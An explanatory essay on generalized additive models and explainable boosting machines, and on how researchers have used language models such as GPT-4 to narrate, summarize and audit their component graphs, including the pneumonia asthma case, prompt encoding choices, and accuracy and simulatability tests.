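# Using language models to read, summarize and audit additive models

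## Additive models and why their graphs need a reader

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input. A GAM for the risk of dying from pneumonia adds an amount for the patient's age, another for body temperature, another for blood pressure and so on, and converts the total into a probability. Each amount depends on only one input, so an analyst can plot it against that input. These component graphs and one constant make up the entire model. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s. A more recent variant, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds the graphs from small decision trees and often predicts about as well as methods too complex for people to read.

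A GAM is therefore a glass-box model, meaning that a person can inspect its full workings directly, without a separate explanation method. Inspecting it still takes time and knowledge of the subject. Since 2023, researchers have been giving the graphs to large language models as text and asking them to describe in writing what the GAM has learned. It seems odd at first to use an opaque language model to explain a GAM that is already transparent.

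### The formula

For a yes/no outcome with probability p, a GAM has the form

g(p) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fk(xk)

Here x1 to xk are the inputs, each f is a component graph, and b0 is a constant, the intercept. The function g(p) = log(p/(1−p)), where log is the natural logarithm, converts the probability p to log-odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2, and a probability of 50% to log-odds of 0. The conversion is necessary because a sum of contributions can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) converts a total s back to a probability.

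The formula does not fix the height of each graph. Adding 1 to every point of the age graph and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the age graph look more alarming. Fitting software removes this ambiguity by centring each graph, which means shifting it so that its average over the training data is zero and moving the offset into the intercept. After centring, a positive value means that the input raises the risk above the baseline given by the intercept, and a negative value means that it lowers the risk below it.

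Some effects depend on two inputs jointly. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Adding an age graph to a cancer graph can't represent this pattern, so modelers add pairwise terms, fij(xi, xj), which they draw as heat maps. The model is still additive, and a person can still look at every term.

Analysts also want to know which terms matter most. One common measure of feature importance averages the size of a term's contribution over all the training cases. Another takes the distance between the highest and lowest points of the term's graph. The two can differ sharply, because a rare condition with a large effect scores low on the first and high on the second.

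### A prediction by hand

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a GAM with pairwise terms to the records of pneumonia patients, and their published figures are enough for a small worked example. About one patient in ten died, which puts the intercept near −2.2. On the age graph, an 82-year-old scores +0.20 and anyone under 50 scores −0.27. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point. The example assumes that the fever adds exactly 1.0, a normal temperature adds zero, and each patient's other inputs cancel out.

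| | Age 82, no fever | Age 82, fever | Under 50, no fever | Under 50, fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Temperature | 0 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Total (log-odds) | −2.00 | −1.00 | −2.47 | −1.47 |
| Probability of death | 12% | 27% | 8% | 19% |

The fever adds 1.0 to both patients' totals, which multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7 in each case. It raises the probability of death by 15 percentage points for the older patient and 11 for the younger. So a contribution doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, and it can't be converted to a probability on its own. A reader who sees only the age graph could easily make the mistake of converting the age term of +0.20 without the intercept. This gives 55%, more than four times the 12% that the model predicts for the 82-year-old without a fever.

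### How an EBM learns its graphs

The first implementation of the EBM came from Microsoft, in the open-source package *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019). *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the training step by step. Training starts from a constant, the log-odds of the outcome's frequency in the training data, so every case initially gets the same prediction. The algorithm computes the residuals, which are the gaps between predictions and actual outcomes. It fits a very small decision tree to the residuals using only the first input, multiplies the tree's output by about 0.01, and adds the result to the model. Then it recomputes the residuals and does the same with the second input. After the last input it returns to the first, for up to several thousand rounds, and stops early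 if predictions on held-out data no longer improve.

The algorithm rotates through the inputs in tiny steps for the sake of the graphs. When two inputs carry overlapping information, an algorithm taking large steps would give most of the credit to whichever came first. Taking small steps on each input in turn means that their order hardly matters.

The small trees also give the graphs their stepped shape. A tree with two leaves cuts the range of an input once, say at age 67, and outputs one number below the cut and another above it. Thousands of such trees on the same input add up to a step function, which is flat between cuts and jumps at them. The software stores that function as a table of intervals and values. To make a prediction, it looks up one value per input and adds them to the intercept. In a toy model of a numerical outcome from *EBM Internals*, part of InterpretML's documentation,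 the intercept is 450, the country "Fiji" contributes 84.55, and a second input between 7.5 and 8.5 contributes 15.45, so the prediction is 550. The graphs plot the same values that the tables store, so anyone reading the graphs is reading the model itself.

After training the single-input graphs, the algorithm tests candidate pairs of inputs on the remaining errors, keeps the most promising pairs and trains them in rotation too. The software repeats the whole procedure on several random resamples of the data, averages the resulting graphs and uses their spread to draw a band of uncertainty around each step. A wide band means that the graphs differed across resamples, often because few training cases fall in that interval.

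It is less clear how far the bands can be trusted. Caruana and colleagues used 100 resamples, drew their bands at one standard deviation and called them pseudo-error bars, because this kind of resampling tends to understate the true variation. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the standard bands as only heuristically justified. They change the training algorithm, replacing the running sum of trees with a moving average, to derive intervals backed by a proof. The bands in an ordinary EBM are useful for spotting where data is thin, but an analyst should probably not treat them as strict confidence intervals.

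The graph describes one fitted model exactly, but another fit can look different. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) trained an EBM on the same pneumonia data. The youngest patients came out at −0.47, with a band from −0.73 to −0.21, compared with −0.27 in the 2015 model. The graphs can also depend on the software version. In February 2024 the package began by default to smooth the graphs and to mix the strict rotation with greedy steps, which go to whichever input currently improves the model most. According to the documentation page for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, this may change the learned graphs.

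### The pneumonia data and the asthma effect

The pneumonia records come from 78 hospitals in 23 US states and cover July 1987 to December 1988. The source database held more than 250 pieces of clinical information, and earlier researchers chose 46 variables with a known or suspected link to death from pneumonia. These include age, existing diseases, blood pressure, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings, all from the first 48 hours in hospital. Caruana and colleagues worked with 14,199 patients, all of them inpatients, of whom 1,542 died.

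In the mid-1990s a research project used these and similar records to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Another system in the project produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana, who had worked on the project, described this to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2017. According to the abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people didn't need a medical background to find the rule suspicious, but they needed the project's doctors to explain it.

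The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so patients with asthma usually went straight into hospital and often into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. The records therefore reflect the risk for asthmatics who received intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

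The project's researchers reasoned that if a simple rule learner had picked up this pattern, the neural networks surely had too. They knew how to correct for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, and they had no way to look for them. So they used logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method whose weights they could read and change.

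Two decades later, the GAM of Caruana and colleagues learned the asthma effect again, and this time the effect was visible in one of the model's graphs. Reading the other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. The original project had not noticed either effect.

### Why accuracy scores miss it

People usually judge a predictive model by its score on test cases that were not used in training. For the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Their GAM with pairwise terms scored 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest (a large ensemble of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The GAM had the highest AUC of the models they tried, even though it contained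 the asthma effect.

The AUC could not have revealed the problem. The test patients went to the same hospitals and received the same kind of care, so the asthmatics among them also died less often. A model that has learned the asthma effect predicts those patients better and scores higher. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that whether the effect counts as an error depends on the use. A health insurer can use the model as it is to forecast deaths under existing care, but a doctor can't use it that way to decide on treatment, even though the AUC is the same for both.

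The same is true outside medicine. Hsiao and colleagues trained an EBM on sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand to predict where an earthquake will make the ground spread sideways. Engineers expect shallow groundwater to make spreading more likely, since more of the soil is saturated. But the model assigned a lower likelihood to sites where the water lay less than 0.7 meters down. The training data included only 21 such sites, two of which had spread. When the researchers altered the graphs to agree with the physics, accuracy fell by 4–5%, so someone choosing between the two versions by test score would have kept the flawed one.

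### What a reader has to know, and how much there is to read

Someone auditing a model by reading its graphs therefore looks for surprising effects, meaning learned patterns that contradict what people know about the field. The cause may be bad data, confounding (as when treatment hides the danger of asthma), chance, or a real discovery. The pneumonia model has several surprising effects besides the one for asthma. Its heart-rate graph is flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute because no patient in the data has a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero, and 91% of patients have that value. The age graph jumps at 67, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement and a change of insurance explain the jump. The graph dips again above 100, where there are hardly any patients and the bands are wide.

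Each graph requires different knowledge. Interpreting the asthma result takes a clinician, interpreting the heart rates takes someone who knows how hospitals filled in their forms, and understanding the jump at 67 takes some knowledge of how Americans got health insurance in the 1980s. Caruana and colleagues would have liked to present each graph with a histogram of the data, summary statistics and links to medical reference pages on normal and abnormal values, which implies that they did not expect the graph alone to be enough, even for experts.

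The number of graphs is another obstacle. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs, and a team willing to take the time can read them all. The same researchers also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. They discussed three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk, and did not try to go through the whole model. That is a reasonable way to explain three predictions, but it leaves nearly all of the model unread.

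The number of graphs to read has grown since. According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, the package now looks for three pairwise terms per input by default when the outcome is a category. For 46 inputs, that would mean up to 138 heat maps on top of the 46 single graphs. The page advises users to choose the number with interpretability in mind, but users tend to keep the defaults. Sorting the graphs by importance helps with a long list, but importance measures how large an effect is, not how strange. An effect that is badly wrong for a small group of patients can therefore rank low when the graphs are sorted by average contribution.

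### SHAP attributions

Much of the work on explaining predictions in words starts from explanations other than component graphs, such as SHAP attributions. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, gives each input a signed number for how much it moved one particular prediction. Roughly, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages those changes over the different orders in which the inputs could appear. It works on any finished model, including a black box, and the numbers for one case add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. But they describe only that case. In a model with interactions, the same age can receive a different attribution in another patient, so even many attributions give only an approximate picture of what the model does with age. Lengerich and colleagues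 conclude that anything a language model writes from such explanations is also approximate. A component graph gives the exact contribution of an input at every value it can take, for every case. The contributions to a single prediction can be looked up in the same graphs, as in the table above, without estimation.

### A language model as the reader

A large language model is suited to reading these graphs in part because its training text covers medicine, soil mechanics and insurance, a wider range than any single analyst can offer, and because it can read the fiftieth graph as easily as the first. In 2023 Lengerich and colleagues gave component graphs to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) did the same.

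A language model may help by reading every graph, including those far down the list, and comparing each with its prior knowledge of the subject from training. It could then write a narration, a description of the additive model in ordinary language, that points the clinician to the few graphs that deserve an expert's time. The expert would still judge those graphs but spend less time finding them. If this works, models that nobody would have read in full would get at least one complete reading.

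The other expectation is that the language model will describe the graphs unreliably. It can produce fluent text whether or not the text agrees with the graph, so people worry about faithfulness, meaning agreement between the narration and the model it describes. Prior knowledge can help or hurt. A language model that has learned that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia may detect that the asthma graph points the wrong way. It may also write that asthma raises the risk, because medical texts lead one to expect that. This would be a sign error on the graph that the audit most needed to catch, and a doctor with only the narration would find nothing wrong.

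Bordt and colleagues are optimistic about pairing language models with additive models, but they accept that nothing guarantees a truthful answer. They advise treating the output as suggestions and hypotheses for human experts to verify. Experts have to go back to the graphs to do this, and the more graphs they have to open, the less labor the language model saves.

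## Turning a fitted model into text for a language model

Lengerich et al. and Bordt et al. use nearly the same procedure to present an additive model to a language model. They fit an EBM, write each graph as a list of numbers, and question the language model about one graph at a time. Then they ask it to combine its summaries into a description of the whole model. They released the procedure as an open-source package, TalkToEBM. At each step the analyst decides what the language model is given, and several of these decisions affect what it later writes.

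### Writing a graph as a list

Because an EBM graph is a step function, a finite list of intervals and values describes it exactly. TalkToEBM writes the list in JSON, a common text format that pairs labels with values. Each label is an interval of the input, and each value is the contribution in log-odds anywhere in that interval. Four intervals of the pneumonia age graph look like this, with dots for the ones in between:

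`{"(18.0, 50.5)": -0.467, … "(77.5, 80.5)": 0.216, … "(81.5, 85.5)": 0.29, … "(88.5, 106.0)": 0.503}`

To find the contribution for an 82-year-old, the language model picks the interval that contains 82 and copies the value 0.29. For a categorical input, the labels are the categories. A short header gives the input's name and type, and two more lists give the lower and upper uncertainty bounds for the same intervals. For patients over 88, the bounds are 0.392 and 0.614.

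The text can match the model exactly only because the graph has steps. With a GAM made of smooth curves, an analyst would have to sample each curve at chosen points, and the text would only approximate the model.

### The prompts

Bordt and colleagues print their complete prompt for a model of who survived the Titanic. It begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions for the whole conversation. The system prompt gives the language model the role of an expert statistician, explains what the graphs of a GAM show and how to read the JSON, and instructs the language model to combine the graph with the dataset description and its knowledge of the real world. A few paragraphs about the dataset follow, and then the first graph.

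The user then asks the language model first to describe the general pattern of the graph, then to point out any surprising regions and suggest causes, and finally to summarize the input's influence in at most seven sentences. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model works through a problem in writing before giving its final answer. In their request for a summary, Lengerich and colleagues also rule out stock remarks, such as the warning that other factors may affect the outcome, because the same warning could easily appear in all 46 summaries.

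After the language model has summarized the last graph, a new query gives it all the summaries and an importance score for each input. Each summary covers one graph, so the summaries alone give little basis for ranking the inputs. GPT-4's summary for respiration rate has about 75 words, and 46 summaries of that length come to about 3,400 words, which is much shorter than the graphs written out as text. However, the final query contains no graphs, so the language model can't recover details that the summaries omit or check the summaries for mistakes.

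The PyPI page for the Python package *TalkToEBM* has an example that shows the effect of the dataset description. The data is fictional and concerns a spaceship, some of whose passengers are transported to another dimension. GPT-4 Turbo received the same graph of the passengers' home planets twice. Without a description, it reported that coming from Europa had a positive effect on "a dependent variable". With one, it wrote that passengers from Europa were more likely to be transported, which is much more useful. But the description also gave it material to speculate, and it suggested that Earth might have better protection against such disturbances, which nothing in the graph supports.

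In April 2026 the package was at version 0.1.2, and its examples still used a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024. Its PyPI page also has a warning that the functions may change. Development seems to have slowed, but analysts can work without the package because the encoding and prompts are short enough to rewrite for any current model.

### Token counts and larger context windows

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. The version of GPT-4 with the largest window could take about 32,000 tokens. The pneumonia model came to 43,592 tokens, even after Lengerich and colleagues had simplified the graphs and rounded the numbers. The longest single graph had 2,345 tokens, so GPT-4 could read any one graph but not the whole model.

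Context windows are now about thirty times larger. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists one million tokens for Anthropic's strongest public model. The software directory TrustList lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's model (*GPT-6.2 Astra*) and one million for a mid-range Google model (*Gemini 4 Neon*). Language models split text into tokens differently, so the old counts are only approximate for these models, but the pneumonia model would fill less than 5% of any of these windows. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, reading it once would cost about 35 cents.

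Some additive models are still too large to give to a language model whole. The pneumonia graphs average about 950 tokens each if the total covers the 46 single inputs. At that length, the hospital readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, which has 3,956 inputs, would need nearly four million tokens, not counting any pairs. GPT-6.2 Astra's input price doubles for requests above 272,000 tokens, which is enough for fewer than 300 graphs of this size.

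Even when the whole model fits in the prompt, there are two reasons to go graph by graph: the language model may not attend equally to every graph, and separate answers are easier to check. Lengerich and colleagues doubted that a language model attends equally to everything in a long prompt. This has probably improved. Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series, stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. But this is a developer's general statement, and it doesn't establish that the fortieth graph in a prompt is read as carefully as the first. Going graph by graph produces a written answer about every graph, and a person can check each answer against one short list. If someone refits the model, only the graphs that changed need a new reading.

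Narrow questions also helped. When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 how much the risk rises on average with five more years of age, it compared two intervals around age 80 and left out the rest of the graph. They took this as a reason to guide a language model from the parts to the whole instead of asking it broad questions.

Some patterns appear only when several graphs are viewed together. The pneumonia model's effects for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain may share a single cause, but a language model that reads one graph at a time sees them as three separate oddities. It can connect them in the final query only if all three summaries mention the direction of the effect. Current context windows are large enough for an analyst to avoid this problem by first collecting a summary of each graph, then including both the graphs and the summaries in the final query.

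### Why the same procedure fails for a black box

Like a random forest, an EBM consists of thousands of trees, but a random forest can't go into a prompt in the same way. Each tree behind an EBM's single-input graphs uses only one input, so all the trees for age add up to one list. A tree in a random forest usually splits on several inputs, so the effect of age in that tree depends on the patient's other values. The trees therefore don't reduce to one list per input, and a reader can learn little about the forest's prediction from the text of a single tree.

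Bordt and colleagues argue that interpretable models have short descriptions, while black-box models are monolithic and their descriptions are too long for a prompt. This argument is weaker now, since a small forest might fit into a million tokens. Lengerich and colleagues also rely on separability, which larger context windows don't affect. A reader can study the components of a GAM one at a time and combine the results without any approximation. A language model given the full text of a forest would still have to work out how hundreds of trees act together, which is also what makes forests hard for people to read.

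The alternative is to give the language model explanations of the black box. *TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) is a dialogue system that uses such explanation methods to answer people's questions about a predictive model in ordinary language. Lengerich and colleagues note that SHAP attributions can also be drawn as graphs whose values are added together, so SHAP amounts to a GAM trained to imitate the black box. The JSON encoding would work for those graphs too, but the language model's summary would then describe the imitation, which they warn could be unstable or open to deliberate manipulation.

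### Simplifying the graphs

EBM graphs often contain many small steps, and each one uses tokens. TalkToEBM can remove minor steps until the text fits a chosen limit, such as 1,000 tokens in an example on PyPI or 2,000 in one from Lengerich and colleagues. Lengerich and colleagues report that this simplification often saves many tokens without noticeably changing the graph's shape.

Small changes can still matter. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the risk of death increases monotonically with age, meaning that it never falls as age rises, and GPT-4 said yes. But in the paper's supplement, GPT-4's list of surprising effects includes a decrease between the ages of 90 and 93. The age graph in the main text is flat over a single interval from 88.5 to 106, so it can't contain this decrease. Either the list came from another version of the graph, perhaps a less simplified one, or GPT-4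 made the decrease up. The same entry mentions repeated age ranges with different contributions, which a single list of intervals should not contain. Rounding the ends of the intervals could have created duplicates, or GPT-4 may have read the lists of bounds as further sets of values. Lengerich and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

If the decrease was real, the answer "yes" was correct for the text that GPT-4 received but wrong for the fitted model. Someone who checked the answer against the simplified text would find no error. The decrease may well have been noise, since few patients are that old, but an audit should leave that judgment to a person who can see the decrease. Simplification also tends to hide small effects that concern few people, which an importance ranking misses too.

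The saving is now trivial for most models. At $8 per million tokens, the longest pneumonia graph costs about two cents to read in full. Removing random wiggles can still be useful, because a language model may describe them as findings. An analyst who removes them should keep the exact prompt text, so that anyone checking the narration can compare it with both the original and the simplified graph.

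### Where zero lies

Centring each graph on an average of zero is only a convention. Some experts prefer to put the lowest point of each graph at zero, so that no contribution is negative. On that scale the four age values above become 0, 0.683, 0.757 and 0.970, and the intercept falls by 0.467, so every prediction stays the same.

In quick experiments, Lengerich and colleagues found that the narrations changed when a graph had both positive and negative values. The language model then focused on which regions add to the risk and which subtract from it, and described the graph's shape less. They had seen human experts who were new to these plots do the same. GPT-4's description of the age graph fits this pattern, since it mentions the general rise and then divides the patients into those below about 67, whose age lowers the predicted risk, and those above about 69, whose age raises it.

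That dividing line partly reflects who was in the data. If the hospitals' patients had been older on average, centring would have moved the whole graph down and the line to a higher age, even if risk rose with age in exactly the same way. A clinician could mistake the line for a medical threshold. A description of the shape would instead give the ages where the risk climbs steeply and where it levels off.

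Putting the lowest point at zero can make it harder to notice what a yes/no input does. On a centred asthma graph, patients with asthma have a negative value, so the text clearly shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk. With the minimum at zero, asthma contributes nothing and the absence of asthma contributes a positive amount. A language model might then write that not having asthma raises the risk, which is equivalent but much easier to overlook. Lengerich and colleagues give no counts for their experiments and used models from 2023, so the size of the effect in current models is unclear. A cautious analyst could keep the centred graphs, state in the prompt what zero means, and ask about the shape in a separate question.

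### Uncertainty bounds

Including the bounds means sending three lists instead of one, which makes the text almost three times as long, but the bounds show how reliable each value is. In the Titanic age graph in the prompt of Bordt and colleagues, passengers aged 2 to 2.5 have a value of −0.308, with bounds from −2.464 to 1.848, so the model contains almost no reliable information about them. Without the bounds, a reader might compare this value with the 0.839 for passengers just older and conclude that two-year-olds were much less likely to survive than three-year-olds.

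GPT-4 did not always interpret the bounds correctly. In its summary for respiration rate, it noted that the bounds of different intervals overlap and concluded that the effect may vary between patients. But the bounds describe uncertainty about the curve, and patients can differ widely even where the bounds are narrow.

Another problem is that TalkToEBM's prompt labels the bounds a 95% confidence interval, which GPT-4 repeated in its description of the age graph. Given the doubts Fang and colleagues raise about the standard bands, an ordinary EBM can't support that label. "Spread across resamples" would be more accurate, and it would be an easy change.

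### Missing intercept and missing pairs

Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient. GPT-4 found the value 0.29, converted it into a probability and answered 57.2%. They count the answer as correct because GPT-4 chose the right interval and made no arithmetic errors. But GPT-4 converted the age term without adding the intercept, as in the earlier worked example. With an intercept near −2.2, the risk is about 13%.

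The encoding contributed to this mistake, because neither the encoded age graph nor the printed Titanic prompt includes an intercept. The Titanic prompt also describes the vertical axis using "logprobs", which normally means logarithms of probabilities, not log-odds. Adding one line with the intercept and the conversion formula would give the language model what it needs for the calculation.

The pairwise terms are a larger omission. Both papers describe a GAM as a sum of single-input graphs, and TalkToEBM has formats for continuous, categorical and boolean inputs but not for pairs. Lengerich and colleagues trained their pneumonia EBM with the default settings except for the number of resamples. InterpretML searches for pairwise terms by default, so the model may have contained terms that no prompt mentioned.

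In such a case, a narration can misrepresent the model even if every sentence in it agrees with the graphs in the prompt. Given only the age graph of the 2015 pneumonia model, a language model would write that young patients have the lowest risk and omit the exception for young patients with cancer.

Length was a good reason to leave pairs out in 2023. The Titanic age graph has 31 intervals, and a heat map for two such inputs would have 961 cells. With bounds, the heat map would need 2,883 numbers, compared with 93 for the single graph. A current context window has room for many such tables, but a long list of cells makes it hard to see which ones are adjacent, and a language model would have to reconstruct the pattern from the labels. Sending each heat map as a grid with labelled rows and columns might help. At a minimum, the prompt should list the omitted pairs and their importance scores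 so that the narration can mention them.

### Text or images

Current language models also accept images, so an analyst could send the same plots people use. A plot shows the shape at once, and a heat map is easier to read as a picture than as a list of cells. The plots of Lengerich and colleagues also mark each training case along the horizontal axis. The JSON doesn't include this information, although an analyst could easily add the number of cases in each interval.

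Images require the language model to read the numbers visually, which is a weakness because perception remains one of the less reliable abilities of current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four related versions of a question correctly on every repetition. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and additional reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on tasks such as reading text in images and tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses.

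These results don't give an error rate for component graphs, because Kelly and colleagues ask questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and they built their questions from ones that at least one model had already failed. Plots have clean lines and labelled axes, and Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 can extract precise numbers from detailed scientific figures. But a language model still has to estimate values from a plot that the JSON gives exactly. It can also easily miss a narrow jump, which the JSON lists as two neighboring numbers. For an EBM, the text is the safer input, and a plot is most useful as a supplement for heat maps and for the person who checks the narration.

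## Testing whether the language model reads graphs correctly

Questions about a component graph are easier to score than most of what a language model writes about a dataset. A few lines of code can compute the right answer from the encoded graph and compare it with the language model's, whereas someone has to judge whether a summary is good.

Suppose a graph has the values v1, v2, …, vm, ordered along the input. The graph is monotone increasing if v(i+1) ≥ v(i) for every i, and monotone decreasing if v(i+1) ≤ v(i) for every i. The largest jump is the largest absolute difference between two neighboring values. In the Titanic age graph that Bordt and colleagues print, the value at age 30 is 0.254. The graph rises at 16 of its 30 boundaries and falls at the other 14, so it is not monotone. The largest jump is a rise of 1.147 at age 2.5, and the next largest is a drop of 1.016 at age 43.

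A reading test measures only whether the language model found what is in the text, so a correct answer may still be unimportant. For example, the jump at age 2.5 could easily be noise, given the wide bounds for the youngest passengers.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 31 graphs

Bordt and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 31 graphs from models of six datasets. Two of the datasets were new to both language models: the pneumonia records, which had never been on the internet, and the Spaceship Titanic data from 2022.

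| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the value at a random point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognizing a monotone graph | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Finding the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-3.5 could hardly do the simplest task, although the researchers noted that a different prompt might have helped. They concluded that the method needs a fairly powerful language model. GPT-4 read 85% of the values correctly, and its mistakes were often on graphs whose numbers had many decimal places. It found most of the largest jumps, even though this requires comparing every pair of neighboring values. The researchers prompted it to list several important jumps before choosing one.

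The scores don't show how far off the wrong answers were. If a language model confuses neighboring intervals at age 12.5 on the Titanic graph, it reports 0.904 instead of 0.910, which hardly matters. The same mistake at age 43 makes it report −0.930 instead of 0.086. The scores also depend on which points the questions cover. If the researchers drew their points uniformly along the axis, about 16% of the questions about this graph would concern passengers older than 67.5, and fewer than 1% would concern the half-year interval that starts at 36.25. Asking one question per interval would test narrow steps as often as wide ones.

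### What a "monotone" verdict is worth

For the monotonicity test, Bordt and colleagues also turned each graph upside down, which gave 62 graphs, 12 of them monotone and 50 not. GPT-4 recognized 11 of the 12 monotone graphs but also called 9 of the other 50 monotone, so 11 of its 20 "monotone" verdicts (55%) were correct. Its "not monotone" verdicts were much more reliable, with at least 41 of 42 correct.

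The 55% depends on how common monotone graphs are. If half the graphs in a model were monotone, about 84% of the "monotone" verdicts would be correct at the same error rates. Strictly monotone graphs are probably rare in a boosted model with many small steps, so 55% seems more realistic.

The researchers say that most of the nine errors were "honest mistakes" on graphs that were almost monotone. This defense is reasonable for a summary, which would be better without details such as the Titanic graph's fall of 0.006 at age 12.5. But in an audit, the analyst may be looking for small reversals, and calling the graph monotone hides them. A more precise question would fix this, such as whether the graph ever reverses direction by more than 0.05, and where.

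GPT-4 was also inconsistent on some of the flipped copies. Turning a graph upside down doesn't change whether it is monotone, so GPT-4 should have been right on both copies or wrong on both, which would make the counts even. Since the counts were 11 and 9, it must have judged the two copies differently for at least one monotone graph and at least one non-monotone graph.

### Simulatability

Looking up values is a small part of understanding a model. A broader measure is simulatability, which is how well a reader can work out a model's outputs from its description alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies that asked people to predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation of it. Such studies are expensive, so researchers began to use language models in place of people.

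A known weakness of this substitution is that a language model can sometimes predict a classifier's answers without any explanation. Poché and colleagues asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers on test cases where the classifier was right half the time, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% given only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations. They apparently shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions very little. When the researchers hid the class names behind neutral labels, the explanation that scored best was one that only revealed which label stood for which class.

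A language model can guess that the risk of death rises with age without looking at the graph. A test should therefore also ask the language model the same questions without the graph, and count only the improvement with the graph as evidence of reading.

Other evidence supports the measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on earlier findings that people tend to rate explanations with higher simulatability scores as more useful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the same evidence in more fluent prose hardly helped GPT-5-mini predict another model's answers. The score seems to depend more on the information in the text than on its style, which is what an auditor would want.

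### The 200 questions of *Agentic-imodels*

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) contains the most detailed simulatability test for predictive models of this kind. It has 200 questions for a language model to answer from a fitted model's printed text alone. In one example, the data come from y = 3x0 + 2x1 plus noise, with a third input that has no effect. A linear regression fitted to this data is printed as y = 2.98x0 + 1.97x1 + 0.03x2 + 0.01. The language model receives this text and a question, such as what the prediction is when x0 is 2 and the other inputs are zero. The answer is 5.97, and a program checks whether the reply is within a tolerance. Because the inputs have names like x0 and x1, prior knowledge of the subject is of little use.

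The questions fall into six categories. The last column gives the share of correct answers to the example question, pooled over all the models in the study, whether or not their text was easy to read.

| Category | Questions | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which input matters most? | 97% |
| Point simulation | 43 | What is the prediction when five inputs with mixed signs are all active? | 27% |
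| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | In which direction does the prediction change when an input rises? | 82% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Which input value produces a given prediction? | 25% |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Where are the decision boundaries? | 87% |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | What is the prediction when the data follows a sine curve? | 46% |

Questions about direction and importance were much easier than those that required several steps of arithmetic. Small differences between questions also had large effects on accuracy. Readers identified inputs with negligible effect 87% of the time in one version of the question, but only 7% of answers were correct in another version, which asked for the single input without effect. Singh and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it suggests that a handful of questions of one type isn't enough to judge a reader.

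### How the search worked

The purpose of the test was to design better models for language models to read. Singh and colleagues gave a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, a single Python file containing a simple predictive model. The agent changed the model, measured its prediction error on 65 datasets, scored it by having GPT-4o answer 43 of the 200 questions, logged both results, and tried another idea. The researchers held back the other 157 questions. The agents were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and nine runs produced 467 new models.

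On the 157 held-out questions, the text of a standard EBM scored 49%. Two evolved additive models, SmartAdditive and HingeGAM, scored 69% and 78%. SmartAdditive builds its graphs from very small trees, much like an EBM, and then smooths them. HingeGAM builds them from hinges, terms that stay at zero up to a threshold and then change in a straight line. Ordinary linear regression also scored 69%, but it can't represent curves. The best predictor among the existing methods, a neural network called TabPFN, scored 17%.

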